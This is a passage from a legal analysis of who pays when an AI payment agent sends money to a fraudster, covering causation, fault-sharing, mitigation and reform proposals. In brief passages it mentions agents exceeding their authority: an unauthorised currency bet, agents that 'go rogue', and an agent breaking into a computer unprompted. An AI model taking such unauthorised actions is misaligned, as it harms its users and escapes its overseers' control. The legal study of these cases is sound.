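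It is also hard to prove how an unpredictable model would have responded to different instructions, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks experiments can help. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that these experiments could include simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails.

Suppose the integrator carelessly left out an instruction to check each approval mark against the distributor's approval system. An expert runs the agent 200 times without the instruction, and it pays the forged invoice 140 times. With the instruction, it pays 60 times, also out of 200. The instruction would therefore have prevented about 80 of every 140 payments, or 57%, which is enough to prove causation if the tests were realistic and the instruction never caused a payment. If the agent still paid 90 times with the instruction, the figure would be 36%, and the distributor would fail to prove causation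 even though the instruction made payment less likely. English judges have been cautious about similar statistical arguments in disease cases.

### When nobody can reconstruct the decision

According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce accepts that a model's opacity can make it hard to establish why something happened, but considers the difficulty no worse than in cases without AI. The Taskforce's July 2026 statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

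If the defendant is to blame for missing evidence, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer failed to measure noise on its ships and a former crew member lost hearing. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce would apply the principle to an application developer that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. If an integrator carelessly failed to save the agent's instructions, a judge could therefore be readier to accept the distributor's account of them. The principle would not help a distributor that had deleted its own logs.

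A more radical exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The claimants had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for several employers, and scientists could not establish which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough to show that each employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that a court might take a similar approach if the nature of an AI system makes the but-for question impossible to answer. But A&O Shearman points out that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. A business that lost money would struggle to persuade a court to extend it, especially if the business could have required its supplier to keep better records.

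The Taskforce also discusses material contribution to damage, which Mishcon de Reya explains is for cases where several parties' mistakes combine and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold.

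Suppose a company has $1.5 million in the bank, and its lender can demand early repayment if the balance falls below $1 million. Agents from three suppliers each send $300,000 to the wrong account, which leaves $600,000. Without any one of those mistakes, the balance would still have fallen to $900,000, so under the but-for test alone, no supplier would be responsible for the lender's demand. Under the material contribution principle, all three could be responsible.

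The distributor does not need this principle for its missing safeguards, because either a bank cap or a working approval gate would have stopped the payments on its own.

### The agent's decision and the fraudster's crime

A defendant whose failure was a but-for cause of the loss can still escape liability if a later event breaks the chain of causation. The Taskforce would usually reject any argument by the integrator that the agent's own decision to pay broke the chain. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

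The fraudster's crime gives the integrator a better argument against liability. The Taskforce compares AI developers with a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal stabs somebody. The Taskforce would make exceptions for AI that was obviously dangerous, and for a defendant that could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misusing a powerful model could do far more damage than misusing a knife.

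The distributor's case is closer to one about an unlocked door, because the fraudster got past controls that were supposed to protect the distributor's money. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief stole valuables, and the decorator had to pay for them. The Court of Appeal accepted that a stranger's deliberate act normally breaks the chain of causation, but made an exception because the decorator had carelessly failed to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened".

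In *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP*, Coulson (2021) relied on that case in a claim over an empty cinema in Leeds. The owner alleged that a visiting architect had left a side door unlocked for an hour, and that an intruder had got in and started a fire, causing about £6.5 million of damage. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to continue, deciding only that it was arguable. Coulson distinguished the claim from cases where the defendant had done nothing, such as one where thieves entered a council's poorly secured building and broke through the wall into a neighbour's storeroom. The council was not liable. An integrator that set up the distributor's credential is more like the architect than the council, because it also acted.

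The result is different when the crime has little to do with the reason for taking care. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and damaged the foundations of a house. Squatters moved into the empty building, and their damage and thefts cost nearly £30,000. The Court of Appeal held that the council did not have to pay that sum. The trial judge had relied on an earlier test, under which a third party's act must have been "very likely to happen", and the appeal judges reached the same result by different reasoning.

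Estates Gazette reports a more generous test for contract claims in an appeal by a landlord, Rubypoint, after a burglary. A party that breaks its contract is liable for a loss partly caused by a third party if both sides could reasonably have foreseen the third party's act when they made the contract. Any company that installs software to pay invoices should foresee forged ones. Similarly, under the American Restatement of Torts, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose carelessness consisted of exposing someone to that crime.

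The integrator is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming the fraudster. That argument would be much stronger if the fraudster had found the owner's home address on an invoice and burgled the house, because payment caps are not meant to prevent burglary.

The distributor's own conduct could also break the chain of causation, but only if English courts found it extremely unreasonable. Thompsons' *When does a risky act break the chain of causation* describes a man with an earlier workplace injury who tripped while he was not using his walking sticks. His original employer was still liable for the fall, but his damages were reduced by a third for carelessness. A court would probably treat the distributor's failure to read the alert the same way, holding the integrator liable but reducing the damages. If a manager had understood the alert on Saturday and deliberately let the agent continue,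 the integrator might escape all liability for the later payments.

### Answering for a supplier's mistake

The Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI, but an employer can still be liable when an employee uses AI carelessly. A party may also owe a non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by giving the work to somebody else. In the Taskforce's example, a hospital trust uses a supplier's diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust is liable even if it chose and used the tool carefully, though it can seek a contribution from the developer.

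Such duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin mention schools, prisons and care homes, where people depend on an organisation for their safety. A court is unlikely to extend them to a company's unpaid invoices. A business that wants its supplier to answer for every mistake, careless or not, should get that promise in the contract.

### Trying to get the money back

Once the distributor read the alert on Monday, it had to take reasonable steps to limit its loss, which lawyers call mitigation. It cannot claim any loss that those steps would have prevented, but the integrator has to prove how much that was.

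The obvious step is to ask the bank to recall the payments. Once a bank has accepted a payment, returning it usually requires that bank's consent, and the fraudster may already have moved the money. Suppose a recall on Monday morning would bring back $90,000. If the distributor requests it immediately, its loss falls to $390,000. If it waits until Thursday and recovers nothing, the court would probably deduct the same $90,000, so the distributor could claim no more than $390,000 of its $480,000 loss.

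Courts make allowances for people dealing with an emergency that somebody else caused. In *Banco de Portugal v Waterlow* (1932), a criminal tricked a British printer into producing Portuguese banknotes. The Bank of Portugal withdrew the whole issue and exchanged the notes people brought in, including many of the criminal's. The printer argued that this had increased the loss, but the House of Lords found the bank had acted reasonably. The distributor could likewise recover the reasonable cost of a prompt recall that failed.

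The integrator should not get a second deduction by calling the unread alert a failure to mitigate. The distributor did not yet know about the fraud, so its carelessness over the weekend is better treated as contributory negligence, meaning fault by the claimant that contributed to its loss. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's example of a user "failing to intervene when errors first emerged".

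### Dividing the remaining $390,000

The but-for test alone does not divide the loss. The technical cap and a working approval gate would each have saved $480,000, and a check at 09:00 on Saturday would have saved $320,000. These savings add up to $1.28 million, but they overlap, so the total counts some of the same money more than once. In a negligence claim, courts therefore consider how blameworthy each side was and how much its conduct contributed to the loss.

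A judge could start by splitting the loss at 09:00 on Saturday. By then the agent had sent four payments worth $160,000. The judge might hold the integrator 60% responsible for those because it configured the credential, but only 15% responsible for the eight later payments, worth $320,000, that a Saturday check would have prevented. The integrator would then owe $144,000 ($96,000 plus $48,000), or 30% of the total loss.

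The order of the deductions affects how much the integrator owes. In *Singularis*, the trial judge first credited the bank with money already recovered, which left about $203.7 million, and then deducted 25% for the company's own fault. Under that method, the loss here falls to $390,000 and the integrator pays 30% of it, or $117,000. If the integrator could instead subtract the whole $90,000 recalled from its $144,000 share, it would owe only $54,000 and keep all the benefit of the recall.

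American states treat careless claimants very differently. The table assumes that the court allows a negligence claim, which is uncertain when the only harm is financial, and that the distributor was 70% at fault.

| Rule | Integrator owes | Distributor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, as in New York and California | $117,000 | $273,000 |
| No recovery for a claimant mostly at fault, as in Texas | $0 | $390,000 |
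| No recovery for a claimant at fault at all, as in Maryland and Virginia | $0 | $390,000 |
| Pure comparative fault, with an enforceable contractual cap of $60,000 | $60,000 | $330,000 |

The 70:30 split compares only the distributor and the integrator, but some states also let a jury assign a share to an absent criminal. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the fault on the fraudster, 28% on the distributor and 12% on the integrator. If the integrator has to pay only its own share, it would owe $46,800. The Restatement would make a defendant that failed to guard against a particular crime cover the criminal's share too, which would raise the integrator's bill to $280,800. Since nobody is likely to find the fraudster, this rule could matter more than the 70:30 split.

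In a contract claim, the court may not have to divide the loss. American courts generally do not reduce contract damages for the claimant's carelessness, although they exclude losses that the breach did not cause or that the claimant should have avoided. An integrator that broke a firm promise about the payment controls could therefore owe most or all of the $390,000, unless a liability cap applied.

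### How England divides a loss

Before 1945, a careless claimant in England could lose the whole claim. Under the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, the court instead reduces the damages by as much as it considers "just and equitable". A distributor 70% at fault can still recover 30%, because England has no cut-off for claimants who are mostly to blame. In *Singularis*, Hale considered a reduction under the Act fairer than rejecting the company's claim entirely.

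The Act also preserves contractual caps, in a provision reproduced in *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence)* from Jamaica's Ministry of Justice. The reduced damages cannot exceed the cap, so the court first calculates the $117,000 and then limits it to $60,000, rather than awarding 30% of the cap, or $18,000.

In contract claims, the availability of a reduction depends on what the integrator promised. The Court of Appeal distinguished the possibilities in *Vesta v Butcher* (1988), and later cases have largely followed it:

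- If the integrator promised that the agent would never release a payment above $25,000 without approval, its liability does not depend on carelessness. The Act does not apply, and the distributor can claim the full $390,000.
- If the integrator promised to use reasonable care but owed no matching duty in negligence, the Act again does not apply.
- If the integrator owed the same duty of care in contract and negligence, the court can reduce the damages to $117,000, even if the distributor sues only in contract.

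A careless integrator may therefore pay less than a careful one that gave a stricter promise. The court could still find that the distributor's conduct broke the chain of causation, or that the distributor failed to mitigate its loss. English courts do not reduce damages for fraud because the victim was careless, so an integrator that lied about the approval gate could not rely on the unread alert to reduce the damages.

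If the integrator has to pay, it can seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 from another party that is liable to the distributor for the same damage. That probably excludes the model's developer, so the integrator would have to claim against the developer under their contract, which may have its own liability cap.

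## Whether existing law is enough

A court can divide the distributor's loss because both the distributor and its integrator made mistakes. It has much less basis for dividing a loss if everyone took reasonable care.

Suppose the distributor's agent receives a letter stating that a supplier has changed banks. The agent emails the supplier to check, the supplier replies that it has not changed banks, and the agent misreads the reply as confirmation. An employee relies on the agent's report and approves a $480,000 payment to the fraudster who sent the letter. The integrator had tested this step 100,000 times without seeing the error, and a judge finds that the employee had no reason to doubt the report.

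On those findings, the distributor bears the whole loss, because its bank followed a genuine instruction and the integrator used the reasonable skill it had promised. Herbosch points out that leaving a loss with whoever suffered it is also a policy choice, since a company that pays nothing for a loss has little reason to prevent another.

A victim can also go uncompensated because nobody can prove that someone's fault caused the loss. Suppose ten of an integrator's customers each lose $480,000, and the integrator's carelessness caused four of the losses. The developer has withdrawn the model, so no expert can tell which four. Each customer can show only a 40% chance that the integrator caused its loss, which is not enough in an ordinary civil case. The integrator therefore pays nothing for the $1.92 million of losses it caused.

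### The case for existing law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English courts can decide who is liable for AI harms by applying existing principles. Herbosch takes a similar view of American negligence and product liability law. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is, and notes that courts already handle uncertain causation when a doctor's mistake may have worsened a patient's illness.

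Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits under existing law rather than new rules, though experts warn that US law may not cover agents that go rogue.

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson argued for waiting before adding new powers. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson would consider them only if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient. Even then, he would not listen only to established AI companies about how to regulate them. He also objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

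That comparison works well for a company that tells its agent to mislead customers. It is less useful for the distributor, which told its agent to check with the supplier and got a wrong answer. Victims also cannot sue under the FTC Act. Ferguson's comment that "audit trails tell the real story" may have more practical effect. Zweifel-Keegan thinks it creates an unofficial federal standard for detailed logs. A conference remark does not bind courts, but a company would be unwise to face an FTC investigation without a record of what its agent did.

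Supporters of existing law can also point to private rules. Card networks promised customers zero liability for unauthorised payments without waiting for a legislature, and they can change their rules when a new kind of fraud appears. A distributor and an integrator can agree in advance who pays for a misread email. But the distributor may have to accept a $36,000 liability cap, and the cloud company's customers in Alice's case have no contract with anyone responsible for her agent.

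Early legislation can create the wrong rule. US regulators had in mind a card lent to a relative when they wrote the exception for furnished access devices, and that exception now leaves many users to pay for an agent's overspending. Courts can make the same mistake, as the majority in *Quoine* arguably did by tying its test to what a programmer knew. A later judge can distinguish an unsuitable precedent more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, but only if somebody brings a case, and a business that can recover at most $36,000 may decide not to sue.

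### Disciplining people and disciplining software

The law controls human agents largely through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt gives several reasons why these work less well on AI agents.

A commission encourages a salesperson who wants money to work harder, but it would not affect an AI agent unless somebody designed the agent to want money. An agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest with its user. Kolt also thinks the usual problem with AI agents is competence rather than motivation. The agent that misread the supplier's email gained nothing from the mistake, so a bonus for accuracy would not have prevented it.

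Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than people can follow, and some tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to evaluate even afterwards. Kolt cites legal scholars who see a basic contradiction in asking people to supervise a system designed to outperform them. A second AI agent could check the first, but it might fail in the same way, and people might trust the two agents more than they should. Nobody can fine or imprison a program, and switching it off may be costly for a business that depends on it.

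These are good reasons not to treat an agent like an employee who could learn from punishment, but weaker reasons to doubt liability for companies, which do care about money. Kolt supports holding companies liable.

Desai and Riedl propose an engineering solution to the problem of motivation. An agent can act on another company's system only by sending requests through an interface, and the system can reject them. They consider this control arguably stronger than the law's control over people. The threat of prison may not stop a bookkeeper from stealing, but a bank can enforce a $25,000 cap whatever the agent is trying to do. They would also train models to follow duties of loyalty and have agents explain their actions so that users can correct or prevent mistakes.

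Engineering of this kind could have prevented most of the losses considered so far, but it costs money, and the distributor did not buy a cap priced at $2,000 a year. Liability can give companies a reason to install such controls. It also determines who pays when they fail, as they did with the supplier's email.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Imposing strict liability on deployers would not change who bears the $480,000 loss, because the distributor that lost the money is also the deployer.

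Liability without fault would matter if the agent belonged to an accountancy firm and had sent away a client's money. The firm would owe the client $480,000 whether or not its testing was adequate, so it would have a reason to set tighter limits and use the agent for fewer payments. Herbosch notes that negligence law is poor at encouraging less frequent use, because a careful defendant pays nothing however often it runs the risk.

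A strict rule for all deployers would be hard to justify because consumers are deployers too. Alice, for example, could owe the cloud company and its customers far more than she could afford, even though she had told her agent to check with her first.

Herbosch would instead make developers strictly liable, and counts suppliers such as the integrator as developers. Suppose an integrator has 1,000 customers, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of losing $480,000 even if everybody takes reasonable care. Together they can expect to lose $2.4 million a year. The integrator could spend $200,000 a year on an improvement that cuts the chance to 0.3% and saves customers $960,000. Under a negligence rule, it might wait until a court decided that reasonable integrators needed the improvement. Under strict liability, it would buy the improvement immediately because it would have to cover the losses itself.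 It could then charge each customer $1,640 a year for the improvement and the remaining losses, less than the $2,400 the customer could otherwise expect to lose.

Herbosch makes exceptions where a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to run the risk, or where the system greatly benefits the wider public. He would also reduce the developer's liability if the deployer was careless. The more a deployer knows, the stricter its duty should be, approaching strict liability for an expert who was well warned.

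The integrator would probably pay for the losses from the misread email, because it could not have warned the distributor about an error it had never seen. It would have a much better defence to the original weekend's losses if it had clearly explained that the agent might accept false approvals.

A supplier may not know how much money is at stake. A customer paying $20 a month could use an agent to buy groceries or to move $20 million. Parcel carriers handle a similar problem by asking customers to declare a package's value and charging more for valuable ones. An agent supplier could do the same, but a law banning all liability caps would prevent this. Any new rule would also have to explicitly cover purely financial losses, since product liability generally excludes them.

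Even under strict liability, a customer must show that the product caused its loss. For negligence claims, Herbosch suggests wider use of compensation based on the probability that the defendant caused the loss, an approach American courts mostly confine to medical cases. Each of the ten customers would receive 40% of its loss, or $192,000, and the integrator would pay $1.92 million in total, which equals the losses it caused. However, six customers would receive money for losses the integrator did not cause, and the other four would receive too little. Another option is to make the supplier disprove causation, which would also give it a reason to keep good logs.

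### Treating the agent like an employee

Some scholars would extend vicarious liability to software. In *Employed Algorithms*, Mihailis Diamantis (2023) proposes that a corporation be liable for an algorithm as it would be for an employee if it substantially controls and substantially benefits from the algorithm.

A human assistant who read "we have not changed banks" as confirmation would be careless, and the assistant's employer would have to pay. Who bears the loss from the misread email therefore depends on who the employer is. If the distributor runs the agent, it still bears the $480,000. If the integrator runs the agent as a bill-paying service, the integrator might have to pay the full amount.

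Vicarious liability is meant to encourage companies to reduce careless errors, since fewer errors would reduce their exposure. But Kolt warns that making liability depend on control could reward companies for controlling their agents less. For example, an integrator might hand the controls to a customer who did not understand them and then deny being the agent's employer. Herbosch considers vicarious liability misplaced altogether because it assumes that the agent is a legal person who can commit a wrong.

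In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of behaviour, instead of looking for intentions in the software, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. As Kolt notes, they argue that using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

An objective standard would help most where the law requires a particular state of mind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee shortly after Ferguson's remarks that US hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main statute applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally, which is hard to show if an agent broke in without being told to. The standard would also help the buyer whose agent offered $40,000 for goods worth $400, because a court could ask whether a reasonable seller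 would have noticed the mistake.

It would do less for the distributor, whose negligence claim does not depend on intent. If the standard applies only to the integrator's testing and design, the distributor still bears the $480,000 loss. If a court instead compares the agent's reading of the email with a careful person's, the integrator may have to pay, and the rule closely resembles vicarious liability.

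### Charging whoever could prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should often place a loss on the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Kolt proposes a related test for AI agents, based on each party's ability to prevent harm and to pay for it. A company's ability to prevent harm would depend on what it knew, such as the results of safety tests, and on whether it could change the agent.

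In the case of the misread email, the integrator could have had a second program reread suppliers' replies for a few cents each. It could have added this check once for all its customers, so it would probably owe the $480,000. The rule would encourage AI suppliers to look for cheap improvements before anyone knew they were needed.

The original weekend case is harder to decide. The distributor could have bought the bank's cap for $2,000. The integrator could have recommended the cap during set-up at almost no cost, but a recommendation alone would not have stopped a payment. The parties could spend as much arguing about whose precaution was cheaper as they would arguing about carelessness.

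Considering a company's resources when assigning liability also creates a conflict between compensation and prevention. If the integrator were nearly bankrupt, the developer would be better able to cover the loss. But the developer may never have seen the integrator's email-checking step, so making it pay might do little to prevent another error.

Because AI agents can be unpredictable, Kolt also questions the usual rule that a defendant is liable only for foreseeable harm. But he warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard might lead large developers to stop building agents for finance and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe. A minimum standard for every agent with payment powers would reduce that risk, because a developer could not avoid the standard by calling its product general-purpose.

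### Certified agents and duties for each party

Banks that block outside agents avoid some risks but also prevent customers from using safe ones. Under the proposal in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but it could block agents that are uncertified or break the rules.

To qualify, an agent would have to get its user's permission for each type of task and log its actions. Permission to compare products would not include permission to buy them, and irreversible transfers would need extra confirmation. Withdrawing permission would cancel the agent's active credentials and stop its pending actions.

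Zhang and Xu also suggest how to divide responsibility. Their principles would apply to the distributor roughly as follows:

| Party | Main duties | When it might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Keep the agent within its permissions, maintain logs and respect revocation | The agent paid without the confirmation its permissions required |
| Platform, here the bank | Secure its interface and accept valid credentials | Basic security failures let the payment through |
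| Account holder | Avoid malicious agents and obey required warnings | The distributor knowingly overrode a warning |
| Certifier | Review agents properly and update standards after known risks | It was grossly negligent in approving the agent |

This division would encourage each party to take the precautions it controls, but it doesn't settle who pays for the misread email. The agent paid without genuine confirmation, so the provider would owe $480,000 if its duty were strict. If the provider only had to take reasonable care, the distributor would bear the loss. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a single liability rule, and their simulations use values they chose instead of data from real disputes.

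Zhang and Xu also recognise that certification could become too lenient, shut out competitors or fall out of date. Banks know their own systems best, but they have a conflict of interest if they certify agents that compete with their own assistants. In that situation, Zhang and Xu see a stronger case for independent certifiers under public supervision.

### Escrow and insurance

Insurance can compensate the distributor without proof that anyone was careless. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source system called the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines insurance-like cover with escrow, where a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met.

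1. The user and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines the task, the deadline and how to judge success.
2. The provider's fee goes into escrow, and the provider receives it only if the task succeeds.
3. If the agent needs the user's own money before anybody can check the result, the user can buy protection from an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk for a premium. The underwriter may require the provider to put up collateral.
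4. If the agent fails in a way the agreement covers, the underwriter reimburses the user and uses the collateral towards the cost.

Escrow alone would protect only the integrator's fee, perhaps $3,000 for the month. With full cover and $100,000 of collateral, the integrator would lose the collateral and the underwriter would pay the other $380,000.

The premium could also encourage better precautions. On the odds assumed earlier, spending $2,000 a year on the bank's cap would cut the distributor's minimum annual premium from $14,400 to $2,400, before the underwriter's costs and profit. An underwriter would probably also require the distributor to bear the first part of any loss, so that the distributor still had a reason to read its alerts.

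Lichtenberg (2026) describes an agent that makes an unauthorised bet when its user asks it to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars (*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). The user may have a claim for breach of contract or negligence, so Lichtenberg goes too far in writing that at present nobody has to repay the user. However, the new system could repay the user more quickly and without a lawsuit.

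The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main difficulty. One faulty update could also cause thousands of losses on the same day, which would be much harder to insure than unrelated accidents. It may be difficult to tell whether a task succeeded. Paying a forged invoice can look like a completed job until the real supplier asks for its money, so the agreement would have to allow enough time for a claim.

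Protection from an underwriter is optional in Hua and colleagues' design, but a legislature could make it compulsory, as most places do for car insurance. Herbosch suggests mandatory insurance for systems such as autonomous vehicles, which benefit many people besides their users. That argument is weaker for an invoice-paying agent, which mainly benefits its deployer. A better reason to require insurance is that a small integrator may be unable to pay a judgment. Requiring it to carry enough insurance would protect customers and outsiders, while larger businesses could decide how much extra cover to buy.

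### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. The most relevant, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Under such a law, the cloud company in Alice's case would have a much stronger claim against the model's developer. The distributor's position would depend on the final wording. A court might decide that a business using an agent is not a third party, or that paying an invoice is what the agent was meant to do, even if the invoice was forged. Either interpretation would leave the distributor with the $480,000 loss. If the law did cover the distributor, it would encourage the model's developer to improve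 its models, but not necessarily the integrator to fix a badly designed approval step.

The other two proposals mainly deal with supervising developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could keep AB 316.

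Senator Warner's record-keeping bill, the AI AGENT Act, could do more for the ten customers who cannot prove what caused their losses. Real-time records might show which four of them the integrator harmed, and those four could then claim their full $480,000 each under existing law, subject to any liability cap.
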